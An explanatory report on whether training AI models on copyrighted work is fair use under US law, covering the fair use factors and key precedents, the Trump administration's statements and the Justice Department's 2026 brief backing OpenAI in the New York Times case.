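# The US government's support for training AI on copyrighted work without permission

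## Fair use and the copies made in training a model

To train a generative AI model, a developer copies whole books, articles, songs and pictures, often by the million and often without the owners' permission. US copyright law normally requires that permission, but its fair use rule allows some copying without it. The dispute is over whether fair use covers copying for AI training.

AI developers hold that fair use covers the copies made in training a model, and the Trump administration sides with them. Many authors, news publishers, film studios and record labels disagree. *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, by the lawyers Dunning and Bepko (2026), described dozens of lawsuits moving towards rulings on the question. A developer copies each work several times while building a product, and the law can treat those copies differently, so it helps to follow one work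 through the process.

### One article, three stages

The Copyright Act gives the owner of a work the exclusive rights to reproduce it, prepare derivative works from it (such as a translation or abridgement), distribute copies, and perform or display it in public. The federal court in Manhattan that is hearing the New York Times's suit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has divided the building of a model into acquisition, training and output. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), a brief in that suit, follows the same division.

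Suppose a developer wants to train a model on a newspaper report published online. A program downloads the page. The developer then converts it to plain text, removes menus, "read more" links and sometimes the copyright notice, discards pages it judges to be junk, and merges the rest into a larger collection. Nearly every step makes another copy. These steps "clearly implicate the right of reproduction", according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), and most of those who sent the Office comments agreed or did not dispute this. Deleting the files afterwards does not undo the copying. Abridging or rewriting the report during preparation may also implicate the right to prepare derivative works.

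Training begins with more copying, this time onto fast storage. Software turns the report into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and feeds them to the model in batches. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, all random at the start. Given the words "The council voted to", it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the report continues with "approve", the software adjusts the weights so that "approve" becomes a little more probable after those words. It does the same for each token in the report and then for the rest of the collection.

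The copies on fast storage also implicate the reproduction right. It is less clear whether the batches that pass through the computer's memory do, because the Act counts something as a copy only if it lasts "for a period of more than transitory duration". A federal appeals court once held that video data held in a buffer for 1.2 seconds did not meet this requirement. The question may matter little, since the stored copies exist anyway.

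Training leaves behind the model's weights, and whether they contain the report is a harder question. Usually the report, like each of millions of other documents, has shifted the weights very slightly, and the model has learned statistical patterns, such as which words tend to follow "council" or how a news story opens. OpenAI told the Copyright Office that weights are just "large strings of numbers". But a pattern can be as specific as a sentence. The researchers A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, whose work the Office drew on, say that when a learned pattern is specific enough, it is the memorised text. One example is Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". When researchers gave Meta's Llama 3 model the first word, it assigned a probability of 20 percent to "green" and then more than 90 percent to each following word. Memorisation is more likely when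 a text appears many times in the training data, and larger models tend to memorise more. How common memorisation is remains in dispute.

If a model can reproduce the council report without the user supplying the text, the Copyright Office sees a strong argument that the weights are themselves a copy, just as a JPEG file is a copy of a photograph even though it contains only numbers. On that view, anyone who duplicated the weights would also be copying the report, even a company that had no part in training. Two early California rulings on such claims reached different results, but on different facts. In 2023 a judge called it "nonsensical" to allege that Meta's models were themselves infringing derivative works, but the complaint had not alleged any copied output. In 2024 another judge let a similar claim proceed against a company that had only downloaded and used an image model, because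 the artists had alleged that the model still contained protected elements of their work.

At the output stage, the model answers a user's question. Most answers will contain nothing that belongs to the newspaper. An answer that repeats the report nearly word for word probably infringes the reproduction right, and one that adapts it may infringe the right to prepare derivative works. Some chatbots also look up web pages when a user asks about recent events, a practice known as retrieval-augmented generation. Retrieving the report this way makes a new copy of it, whether or not the model trained on it. News publishers worry about this separately from training.

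### Ideas, facts and expression

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not the ideas or facts expressed. If a newspaper reports that the council approved a bridge and what it will cost, anyone may report the same facts in different words, but the reporter's sentences belong to the newspaper. The Supreme Court set out this principle in *Feist*, a 1991 case that the Justice Department quotes. Authors have a right to their own wording, while everyone else may "build freely upon the ideas and information" it carries.

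Developers rely heavily on the distinction between protected expression and unprotected facts and ideas. They argue that a model learns only grammar, facts and the general shape of a news story, which anyone may learn. But developers get this unprotected material by copying protected sentences whole, and the model trains on the sequence of words in those sentences. The distinction can therefore show that a particular output is lawful, but it does not by itself excuse the copies made earlier, for which the developer needs fair use.

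### The four factors

Judges invented fair use, and Congress wrote it into section 107 of the Copyright Act in 1976. The section, *Limitations on exclusive rights*, gives six examples of purposes that may qualify, in a list that is open-ended: criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research. Fair use is a defence, so the developer has the burden of proving it. A court must consider at least four factors when deciding whether a use is fair.

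1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Here courts look for transformative use, meaning copying for a new purpose or with a new character. Some have also considered whether the copier obtained the work lawfully, which matters for developers who downloaded books from pirate libraries, websites that offer unauthorised copies.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Copying a novel or an unpublished manuscript is harder to justify than copying a published factual work, so a newspaper has a weaker hand on this factor than a novelist.
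3. The amount used, and how important that portion is to the whole. Training normally takes all of it. Courts have nonetheless allowed complete copying where the purpose called for it and the public saw little of the result.
4. The effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value. The plainest harm is market substitution: a reader gets the council report from a chatbot and never visits the newspaper. Rights holders want courts to count lost licence fees as well, and some want them to count market dilution, a contested theory on which AI output can harm a work by competing with it even if it copies none of its wording.

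Congress did not assign weights to the factors or set a threshold for fair use. The House committee that reported the 1976 bill said it had "no disposition to freeze the doctrine in the statute", particularly while technology was changing fast, and that courts must be free to adapt it case by case. In practice, courts' findings on the first factor have often shaped their findings on the rest. The legal scholar Barton Beebe, whose count the Copyright Office cites, studied fair use decisions from 1978 to 2005. All 13 appeals court opinions that found a use transformative also found it fair, as did 27 of the 29 such trial court opinions. This helps explain why the two sides argue so hard over whether training is transformative, though Beebe's figures predate a 2023 Supreme Court decision that made it harder to show that a use is transformative.

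### The precedents both sides cite

*Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a Supreme Court case about a song parody, made transformative use central to fair use analysis. The Court asked whether a new work merely takes the place of the original or "adds something new, with a further purpose or different character". The more transformative the work, the less its commercial nature counts against it. Developers often quote this reasoning, but rights holders can quote the parts of the opinion that reject bright-line rules and require courts to weigh all the factors together.

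*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) is the closest of the four to AI training in scale. Google had scanned more than twenty million library books without permission so that people could search them. The Second Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind the Manhattan court in the New York Times case, held that this was fair use. The case summary in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Google Inc* (2015) explains that the search tool gave the public information about the books and showed only short snippets, which made a poor substitute for buying a book. Some lost sales did not change the result. For developers, the case shows that copying entire works by the million can be lawful. Rights holders stress the snippets, because Google's product did not write anything that a reader might choose in place of a book.

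*Google v. Oracle* (2021) gave developers stronger support. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from Oracle's Java platform so that programmers who knew Java could write for Android phones, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc* (2021). The Supreme Court held that this was fair use as a matter of law. Google had copied the code exactly, but it did so to build a new platform on which other people could create, and the Court told judges to weigh the public benefits of the copying under the fourth factor. A developer can describe a language model in nearly the same terms. But news articles and novels are not much like the copied lines, which were part of a user interface and, as the Court stressed, were bound up with ideas that nobody can own. The law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman singled out this feature of the code in its account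 of the decision.

But two years later, in *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against a claim of fair use. In 1984 the magazine Vanity Fair had paid Lynn Goldsmith $400 for one-time use of her photograph of the musician Prince as a reference for Andy Warhol, who also made other pictures from it. In 2016 Warhol's foundation licensed one of these to a magazine publisher for $10,000, and Goldsmith received nothing, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023). The trial judge sided with the foundation. The Supreme Court ruled only on the first factor, which it held favoured Goldsmith because both pictures were used to illustrate magazine articles about Prince, the use was commercial, and the foundation had no separate justification for copying her photograph. Adding new expression was not enough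 by itself to tip the factor in the foundation's favour, according to the summary in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Andy Warhol Found. for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023).

This gave rights holders two arguments they had lacked or struggled to win with. If a model produces articles for the same readers newspapers serve, they can say that the copying and the original share a purpose, even though the technology differs. They can also ask why the developer needed to copy their work in particular. A parodist has to borrow from the song being mocked, but a developer can train a model on news without using any particular report.

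The decision also helps developers, because the Court required judges to examine the specific use that the plaintiff challenges. A developer can cite that rule to argue that training should be judged separately from anything a chatbot later writes. Much of the current litigation depends on whether courts accept that separation. The training copies look private and harmless if judged alone, but if a judge considers the product the developer was building, competition from its output becomes relevant again.

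### What losing would cost

A developer that loses on fair use could owe damages out of proportion to any proven loss. Under section 504 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2025), a rights holder may choose statutory damages, which need no proof of actual loss, in place of actual damages and the infringer's profits. These damages normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work. A court may award up to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful, or as little as $200 if the infringer proves that it had no reason to know it was infringing. Courts must waive statutory damages for certain libraries, schools and public broadcasters that reasonably believed their copying was fair, but this exception does not cover companies.

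The award depends on the number of works, not on how many times the developer copied each one. For one million works, the ordinary minimum is $750 million and the wilful maximum is $150 billion, and a judge cannot go below the minimum just because the total looks absurd. All the parts of a compilation count as one work, which could reduce the award for a newspaper if a court treated each day's edition as one work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over books from pirate libraries. Dunning and Bepko put that at about $3,000 a book, four times the ordinary minimum. A court may also order the destruction of infringing copies.

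### Who can decide

The Constitution gives Congress the power to grant copyrights, and Congress can change section 107. Within constitutional limits, it could exempt training outright or require developers to pay for it. Until Congress does so, the courts decide what the existing section means, one case at a time. A trial judge's ruling settles the case at hand, an appeals court's ruling binds the trial courts beneath it, and a Supreme Court ruling binds all lower courts.

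The President can recommend legislation, as the White House did in March 2026, and sign or veto what Congress passes, but he cannot rewrite the fair use section of copyright law himself or rule on what it means. His Justice Department can tell a court what the government thinks through a statement of interest, as it did in the New York Times case on 1 September 2026. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges must reach their own reading of a statute, so the court does not have to accept the department's view or that of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office and advises Congress. The department cited that decision when it urged the court to give no deference to the Office's report.

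## What the President and the White House said

President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, his first on AI, on 23 January 2025, three days after taking office. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contained nothing about copyright. It made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told agencies to review their actions under President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and to suspend or undo any that hindered that policy. He also gave three advisers 180 days to produce an AI Action Plan. Two of them later spoke publicly about fair use: Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, and David Sacks, a technology investor who advised him on AI and cryptocurrency.

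The government asked the public on 6 February what the plan should contain, and stopped taking comments on 15 March. It received 10,068, not counting duplicates and off-topic submissions, according to *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, the web page where NITRD, a federal research office, published them. The White House (2025) announced the total in April and described comments on chip manufacturing, supply chains, model development, workforce training and research. It did not list copyright, although some technology companies had pressed for more freedom to train on copyrighted work.

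The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July, does not mention fair use either. The trade magazine Publishers Weekly, in *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025), found a single reference to intellectual property in the plan's 23 pages, in a passage on security risks to American AI companies and their "talent, intellectual property, and systems". That passage seems to be about protecting AI companies' own intellectual property, not about their copying of other people's work.

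Sylvia Varnham O'Regan of The Information reported that people working on the plan considered including recommendations that could have affected the dispute between AI companies and copyright holders. The Association of American Publishers, whose president said it had spoken with the administration during the drafting, welcomed parts of the plan and pointed out that it did not weaken copyright in the way some technology companies had wanted. Trump gave a speech late that afternoon.

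### The speech of 23 July 2025

Trump spoke in the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium in Washington, at an AI summit hosted by the All-In podcast and the Hill and Valley Forum. The official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2025), has index entries for coal, tariffs and air strikes on Iran but none for copyright. The copyright passage is about 300 words long in the Institute for Policy Innovation's transcript, *President Trump's Comments on Copyright & AI*, and Publishers Weekly thought it was unscripted. In it, Trump made three claims without separating them, though they need different kinds of support.

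One of Trump's arguments was that learning is not copying. "When a person reads a book or an article, you've gained great knowledge," he said, adding that this does not mean the reader has broken copyright law. He is right about facts and ideas, but a developer, unlike a reader, has to duplicate a book to train a model on it. Readers have also usually bought or borrowed the book. Trump did not mention pirate libraries, although a federal judge had ruled against Anthropic weeks earlier for building a collection of books from them.

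He also said that paying for "every single article, book or anything else" was "not doable" because AI companies would face thousands of contract negotiations "for every time we use AI". This confused training with use, since a developer would normally negotiate a training licence once, before training, and not each time somebody asked the chatbot a question. He also treated the choice as paying for every work or for none, which leaves out deals with large owners and collective licensing, where one body sells permission on behalf of many owners.

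Trump asserted that licensing is impractical but offered no evidence. Such evidence could help a developer, because courts sometimes consider, under the fourth fair use factor, whether a workable market for permission exists. But the difficulty of licensing would not by itself make the copying lawful.

His remaining claim was about competition. "China's not doing it," he said of payment, and American companies "have to be able to play by the same set of rules". He gave no support for this either. None of the four fair use factors concerns what foreign rivals pay, so the claim is a better reason for Congress to change the law than evidence of what the law already permits. The same is true of his conclusion that "we have to allow AI to use that pool of knowledge", because training that is already lawful doesn't need to be allowed.

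Trump did concede something to rights holders when he said, "Of course, you can't copy or plagiarize an article." The natural reading is that a chatbot may not give its users somebody else's article. He plainly didn't mean to rule out training, even though training starts with copying the article, because he went straight on to contrast copying with reading an article and learning from it. On this reading, the New York Times could still object to answers that repeat its reporting word for word, but not to training.

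The music industry newsletter Complete Music Update, in *Getting AI companies to agree to licensing deals with copyright owners* (2025), concluded that Trump had "very much bought the tech sector's official line". He more likely got the argument from his own staff than directly from the industry, since Sacks had been saying much the same thing for weeks.

### What his advisers said

At the start of July, Sacks had welcomed a court ruling that Anthropic's training on books was fair use. He wrote that without fair use for training data, models "would be crippled" and the United States would lose to China, which would "train on all the data regardless". The legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World pointed out that the news extract he praised left out the other half of the ruling, on the pirated books, so his view of that half was unknown (*AI Czar David Sacks praises report of Judge Alsup's fair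 use decision*, 2025).

Sacks went into more detail on the All-In podcast, as MRC Free Speech America (2025) reported. If a model outputs "something that's identical" to a protected work, he said, "obviously, that's a violation", but a model that transforms what it reads and produces its own work is doing what a human reader does. Trump drew the same distinction three weeks later. Sacks gave "positional encoding" as an example of the transformation. Positional encoding is how a language model keeps track of word order, and it has no bearing on whether a use is transformative in the legal sense.

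Three days after the speech, Sacks (2025) posted a summary of it on X. He wrote that Trump had "reaffirmed that AI models aren't allowed to plagiarize outputs" but had said that training does not violate copyright law. In the speech, Trump had said that a person who reads does not violate copyright law and had then asked for AI to have the same freedom, a comparison that Sacks turned into a claim about the law. Publishers Weekly had understood Trump to want "a single federal standard" for the use of copyrighted material, but Sacks placed the call for one standard in a passage about state regulation of AI. Sacks's reading makes more sense, because copyright is already federal law.

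Other officials were more cautious. Some told Politico after the speech that the administration thought the courts should decide whether training was legal, Publishers Weekly reported. On 30 July 2025 Kratsios, the President's science adviser, said the same in public, in remarks quoted in Axios' *What they're saying* (2025). "There's not a lot the executive branch can do on that," he said of fair use. He said the question was "now sitting in the courts" and that Congress "could potentially try to tackle" it, though he called the subject quite controversial.

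### The order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In its opening, he said he had "revoked my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". He wanted a single national standard, agreed with Congress, that would override conflicting state rules on AI, and he commissioned the legislative recommendations that became the March 2026 framework. The standard was to protect children, prevent censorship, keep communities safe and ensure respect for copyrights, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework*.

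The list now included copyright, which was absent from the January order, but "respect" for copyright does not determine whether developers need permission to train on protected work. AI developers also say they respect copyright, and they think that training does not infringe it. Sriram Krishnan, who was the senior White House policy adviser on AI until the summer of 2026, later gave some indication of what the administration had in mind. On 28 July 2026, speaking as a private citizen on the legal podcast Law, disrupted, he described the order's protections as "four Cs": creators, communities, children and censorship. His example for creators was somebody who makes a song and pretends to be Taylor Swift, which is impersonation. A singer could be fully protected from impersonation and still have no say over whether a developer trains on her recordings.

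### The March 2026 framework

The White House published the recommendations on 20 March 2026 as its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The third of its seven parts covers intellectual property and begins with AI output. The White House wrote that creators and publishers should be protected from output that infringes their work, so long as this does not undermine "lawful innovation and free expression". This repeats Trump's concession about plagiarism in more careful language.

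The White House said that the administration believes "training of AI models on copyrighted material does not violate copyright laws". It gave no reasons. The claim has no exception for books from pirate libraries or for models that memorise their training data, and it does not distinguish a chatbot that competes with newspapers from a tool that detects spam. Because fair use depends on the facts of each case, the claim is broader than any single ruling could be.

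But the administration acknowledges in the same sentence that "arguments to the contrary exist" and supports letting the courts resolve the issue. It could have asked Congress to write its position into section 107, but instead said lawmakers "should not take any actions that would impact the judiciary's resolution" of the question. On its face the request is even-handed, since it opposes both a law that exempts training and a law that makes developers pay for it. It is also a change from July 2025, when Kratsios described fair use as something Congress might take up.

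If Congress does nothing, the courts will determine who gains. Until they rule, developers can keep training at the risk of very large damages if they lose, and rights holders can keep suing but cannot get a quicker answer from lawmakers. The Recording Academy, which represents musicians and awards the Grammys, described the White House's deference to the courts as "a concession to creators" in its article *White House Proposes New National Framework for AI*, because it left them a way to press their claims. That description is partly fair, since a statutory exemption would have ended those claims. But rights holders could already sue, so the White House was only promising not to take that right away.

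In the framework's one practical offer to rights holders, the White House suggested that Congress consider letting them "collectively negotiate compensation from AI providers" without risking antitrust liability. Antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices, so rival newspapers or record labels risk breaking it if they agree on a price for their work. Collective negotiation would answer part of Trump's objection that developers cannot make thousands of separate deals, because a developer could make one deal with a group representing thousands of owners.

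However, the White House said any such law should not address "when or whether such licensing is required". Rights holders could bargain together, but a developer could refuse to bargain. The arrangement could become very valuable if the courts find that training is not fair use, but if they find that it is, developers would not need permission.

*Trump's copyright deal* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) sees no contradiction in offering licences while believing that nobody needs one. Its author had already told a Senate subcommittee that "fair use and licensing are not mutually exclusive". A developer might pay for material it could lawfully copy for free, for instance to get clean files, paywalled articles or freedom from lawsuits. It would presumably pay less for those benefits than for permission it needed.

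In its remaining recommendations on intellectual property, the White House asked Congress to consider a federal law against the unauthorised use of AI-generated replicas of a person's voice or likeness, with exceptions for parody, satire, news reporting and other protected speech. It also asked Congress to keep watching the copyright cases and to judge whether creators need "additional protections". This leaves room for later legislation, which is slightly at odds with the request not to influence the outcome now.

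In the framework, the White House also wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". The proposal did not mention rights holders, but depending on how Congress drafted the ban, it might block state laws that make developers disclose their training data. Without that disclosure, authors may not know whether a developer copied their books, which makes it hard for them to sue.

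### What force the statements have

None of these statements changed copyright law. They do differ in what they can do.

| Date | Statement | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | Binds federal agencies; gives nobody a right to enforce it in court |
| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Sets out policy; has no binding force of its own |
| 23 July 2025 | Trump's speech | None |
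| July 2025 | Remarks by Sacks and Kratsios | None; Sacks posted his summary from an account marked "Personal views only" |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Binds federal agencies; cannot amend the Copyright Act |
| 20 March 2026 | The March 2026 framework | Advises Congress, which may ignore it |
| 1 September 2026 | Statement of interest in the New York Times case | Tells the court the government's view, which the judge may reject |

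The executive orders have the most legal force of these statements, but they are the least relevant to fair use. A president's order can bind federal agencies within the limits of his powers, as IAPP's *AI in every home* noted when it contrasted the July 2025 orders with the Action Plan. But a dispute over training is normally a private lawsuit, in which a publisher sues a developer and a judge applies a statute, and no agency has to approve anything. Trump could order every agency to remove obstacles to AI, as he more or less did in January 2025, without affecting the publisher's claim.

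The administration's lawyers told the Manhattan court in a statement of interest of 1 September 2026 that the public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm" (Richer, 2026, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*). *Trump administration escalates AI training defense with US court statement* (Whitford, 2026) reports that the administration had not directly addressed a court on the question before and describes the filing as its "most forceful action to date".

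The administration's support for training without permission became firmer over a little more than thirteen months. It began as a remark that officials quickly qualified, then became a written statement of belief that acknowledged doubt, and finally an argument that government lawyers asked a judge to accept. On payment, the administration moved slightly toward copyright owners. Trump had dismissed deals with every owner as impossible in July 2025, but by March 2026 the White House was willing to help owners bargain as a group, as long as no one was required to bargain with them.

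The September filing also made the White House's deference to the courts less useful to rights holders, who now faced the federal government as well as OpenAI in court, where the White House had said they should take their case. Kratsios had talked as though the executive branch would wait for the courts to rule, and the framework can be read the same way. The White House had never promised to stay silent until then, so the filing broke no promise. The administration's position had not changed again by 26 November 2026, when *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) still gave the framework and the September filing as its view.

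## The Justice Department's brief in the New York Times case

The New York Times case is one of about a dozen lawsuits before the same judge. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, sued OpenAI in September 2023 for training its language models on authors' books. The Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on 27 December that year. In April 2025 a federal judicial panel combined these and similar suits and sent them to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026).

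Five of the suits come from news organisations: the Times, the Daily News, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and the digital publisher Ziff Davis. The trade site PPC Land reports that, by their count, OpenAI took 10.8 million articles. If Stein accepted that number, treated every article as a separate work and rejected fair use, damages at the ordinary statutory minimum would total $8.1 billion.

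Stein has narrowed the cases but has not ruled on fair use. He dismissed some of the Times's claims in April 2025 and more in August 2026, according to *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* by OpenAI, a defendant. But in October 2025 he let the authors pursue claims over what ChatGPT writes. His decision gave examples of answers that drew on the work of the novelist George R.R. Martin, according to the Syracuse Law Review's *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim*.

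During 2026 the two sides fought mostly about evidence. In January a federal judge told OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs, Law360 reported. At a hearing later that month, Stein considered whether the plaintiffs could read OpenAI's messages with its lawyers about deleting pirated data. He said the messages might be privileged but that the company's shifting stance was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). In March Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating books and articles. In July the publishers asked for sanctions, saying OpenAI had refused to provide information on how it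 trains its systems and how people use them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### The government steps in

The U.S. Department of Justice filed its statement of interest on 1 September 2026, three days before the parties' main motions were due. It was apparently the government's first brief in an AI training case, according to Reuters' *US government backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case* (2026).

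A federal statute, section 517 of title 28, lets the department send lawyers to represent the country's interests in any pending lawsuit. Unlike outside groups that want to file amicus briefs, the department doesn't need the judge's permission. Matthew Sag, a law professor who has argued for more than a decade that this kind of copying is fair use, called the filing "a huge victory for OpenAI" and wrote that the government uses such statements sparingly.

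For simplicity, the department referred only to the Times and OpenAI, but it said its arguments applied to every party, including the book authors. It also said the government had not authorised OpenAI's copying. If it had, a separate statute could have required the publishers to sue the government instead of OpenAI.

The department began with national security. It cited a warning from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that failing to adopt AI could hinder intelligence analysis and the use of drones. It also cited a June 2026 executive order on advanced AI, and argued that legal rules that slow American developers give an advantage to foreign adversaries who do not have to follow them. Sag would be surprised if a court gave the national security argument as its reason for reading section 107 one way or the other, but not if the argument had some unstated influence.

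The department's second interest was the correct reading of federal law. It quoted the March 2026 framework's claim that training does not violate copyright laws, but added the words "in and of itself", which limit the claim to training alone. The brief did not mention that the White House had acknowledged contrary arguments.

### Licence fees, large companies and old media

The department also argued that if AI developers had to pay for training material, perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford to build language models, leaving the public with an oligopoly of developers. It said most of the money would go to established news organisations, because they have published the most text, so the fees would "function primarily as large subsidies for old mainstream media companies".

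A large fixed cost would plausibly hurt a start-up more than Microsoft. But the department did not estimate what licences would cost, and the effect depends heavily on how owners set the price. A fee that rose with a developer's revenue would burden a small company much less than a flat fee would. The argument also fits this case somewhat less well, since the defendants are among the companies most able to pay.

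The department argued that small publishers benefit from language models. It described an independent writer and former physics teacher who used a model to help him challenge the Times's reporting on data centres' water use. It also suggested that a writer with little money could use a model to make a picture for an article, which might otherwise require "a photographer or license". This would save the writer money, but the photographer would lose a sale, and many rights holders would cite the same example as evidence of harm.

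### Why training is "extraordinarily transformative"

The department limited its argument to the copies a developer makes to feed works into a model. It relied on the rule in *Warhol* that judges must examine the specific use in dispute, and gave older examples of courts doing so. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed people to record television programmes for private viewing, but said that selling the recordings might not be allowed. In the Google Books case, the Second Circuit looked separately at the search tool, the snippets and the copies that Google gave to libraries, and approved all of them.

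The department therefore concluded that ChatGPT's later output should have no bearing on the fairness of training, on the first factor or on "any other aspect". Nearly everything else in the brief depends on separating training from output. Courts have disagreed about that separation, and the Google Books decision only partly supports it, because the judges there considered what the public could see.

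With outputs set aside, the first factor is fairly easy for OpenAI to win. The department reasoned that journalists write articles to inform or entertain readers, while OpenAI copies them to build a model that has learned patterns of vocabulary, grammar and knowledge. The model can then edit an email, translate a passage or write a comic sketch. The department called this use "extraordinarily transformative" and quoted a judge's phrase from the Anthropic case, "transformative—spectacularly so". It compared OpenAI to Google in the Oracle case, where Google had also made exact copies to build something new.

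OpenAI's profits did not change the department's view because, under *Campbell*, profit carries little weight when a use is highly transformative. Section 107 lists news reporting and criticism as examples of fair use, and much of that work is also commercial.

The department used a footnote to answer publishers' likely objection that OpenAI copied entire articles. The footnote covers the second and third fair use factors, which the department expected to have little effect on the outcome. It relied on the Second Circuit's reasoning about Google Books that the third factor mainly concerns how much of a work the public gets to see, because only that can replace the original. On that reasoning, copying an entire article should not count against the developer, because training alone shows the public nothing.

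In the same footnote, the department wrote that even at the output stage, "at most a very small fraction" of answers would reveal protected parts of an article. It cited no count to support this factual claim. In another footnote, it called such answers a "tiny sliver of anomalous reconstructive outputs" and argued that they could not justify a penalty that threatened training as a whole. To describe OpenAI's precautions against such answers, it relied on OpenAI's own account, from a slide on the court's docket. These answers may well be rare, but the government was not a party to the case and had no evidence of its own, so on this point its brief adds little to what OpenAI had already told the judge.

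### Competing outputs and the example of Joan Didion

On the fourth factor, harm to the market, the department started from the Second Circuit's statement that some lost sales are not enough. The court had looked for "significant substitutive competition", meaning the copier gives people enough of the author's expression to replace buying the work. Training reveals none of that expression to anyone, so the department reasoned that it cannot replace the work and that any harm from later outputs comes from a different use.

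The department also argued that, if a judge looked at outputs anyway, an output could cause harm that copyright recognises only if it was substantially similar to the protected parts of the original. By this test, a chatbot that gives a reader the facts of a newspaper's council report in different words does the newspaper no such harm, even if the newspaper loses that reader. The same goes for a detective novel written with AI, because nobody owns the genre. The department took this point from an article by the law professor Edward Lee, along with an appeals court's remark that no poet can claim copyright in the form of a sonnet.

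The test excludes market dilution. A California judge had endorsed that theory in a ruling for Meta, and the department called his analysis "deeply flawed". It objected that he had treated training and output as one continuous use, had compared whole genres instead of particular works, and had addressed dilution without written arguments on it from the parties. His comments on dilution were also dicta, remarks that were not needed for the result and so do not bind other courts. In a footnote, the department dismissed the Copyright Office's support for a similar theory.

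The department gave the example of the novelist and essayist Joan Didion. As a teenager, she typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories "to learn how the sentences worked", and she came to regard him as the greatest influence on her writing. She later published books that competed with other authors' books. If learning and publishing were a single use, the department argued, Didion would have owed Hemingway something every time she published.

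The example is effective against the idea that copying to learn becomes wrongful as soon as the learner competes with the teacher. Didion copied whole stories, which makes her a better comparison than the reader in Trump's speech, who copied nothing. But the department overstated what the Meta judge's reasoning would mean for her. He worried that models could "flood the market with competing works", which one novelist could not do. Market harm is also only one of the four fair use factors. A court that counted Didion's later books as market harm could still find that her typed pages were fair use, because the harm would be so slight.

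The disagreement is about scale. The department thinks that competition copyright permits from one writer is still permissible when a model produces competing works cheaply and in large numbers. Supporters of the dilution theory think that enough of these works can destroy the incentive that copyright exists to protect. The Didion example doesn't show which view is right.

As a fallback, the department cited the Oracle case to argue that the public benefits of training would outweigh competitive harm even if that harm counted. It pointed to a mathematical conjecture that an OpenAI model had disproved and to advances in protein design. It also said that writers at the Times were using language models to "conceptualize and edit" articles. Its source for that claim was an article about a stern warning from the Times to its freelance writers over AI use, which suggests that some of them use it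 but not that the newspaper approves.

### What the brief leaves open

The department took no position on whether licensing would be financially or logistically feasible, although Trump had called paying for every work impossible. It claimed only that requiring payment would at least slow innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage against rivals in countries that do not consistently respect US intellectual property.

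The department did not explain this retreat, but Trump's claim would have been hard to defend without qualification. In the same footnote, the department says that publishers have already sold developers special access to live, paywalled and proprietary material, and that they could go on doing so whatever the courts decide about training. Sag wanted the department to go further. He accepts that owners can license millions of rights together, as songwriters do, but thinks this cannot work for the billions of works developers need.

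The department wrote in its closing paragraph that fair use "hinges on the specific facts and uses at issue in each case". That is standard doctrine, but it is more cautious than anything the White House had published. The department then asked for something close to a general rule, saying it would be "legally incorrect" to impose liability so broad that training would usually require a licence. Stein could rule against OpenAI without contradicting that statement if he did so for a reason specific to the company, such as where it got its books.

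The brief does not discuss pirated books. The department mentioned acquisition as a separate stage that may raise separate questions, then moved on to training. The omission matters most in the authors' case, where the plaintiffs had spent months trying to find out why OpenAI deleted pirated data. The department also did not discuss retrieving web pages to answer users' questions. This may be a more immediate threat to a newspaper than training, because the retrieved pages can include articles published that morning.

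The department wrote that a wholesale rewriting of copyright principles for AI would be a matter for "the People and their elected representatives". Five months earlier, the White House's framework had asked Congress not to do anything that would affect the courts' decision. The two positions are consistent if the administration is right that training is already lawful, because the rewriting would then create a new right to be paid for it. The department did not want a judge to create that right, and the White House did not want Congress to create it while the cases were pending, so under these positions rights holders could not get it from either for the time being. The department added that Congress would have to respect "any applicable constitutional constraints", which suggests that it might challenge such a law.

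### How scholars and the publishers answered

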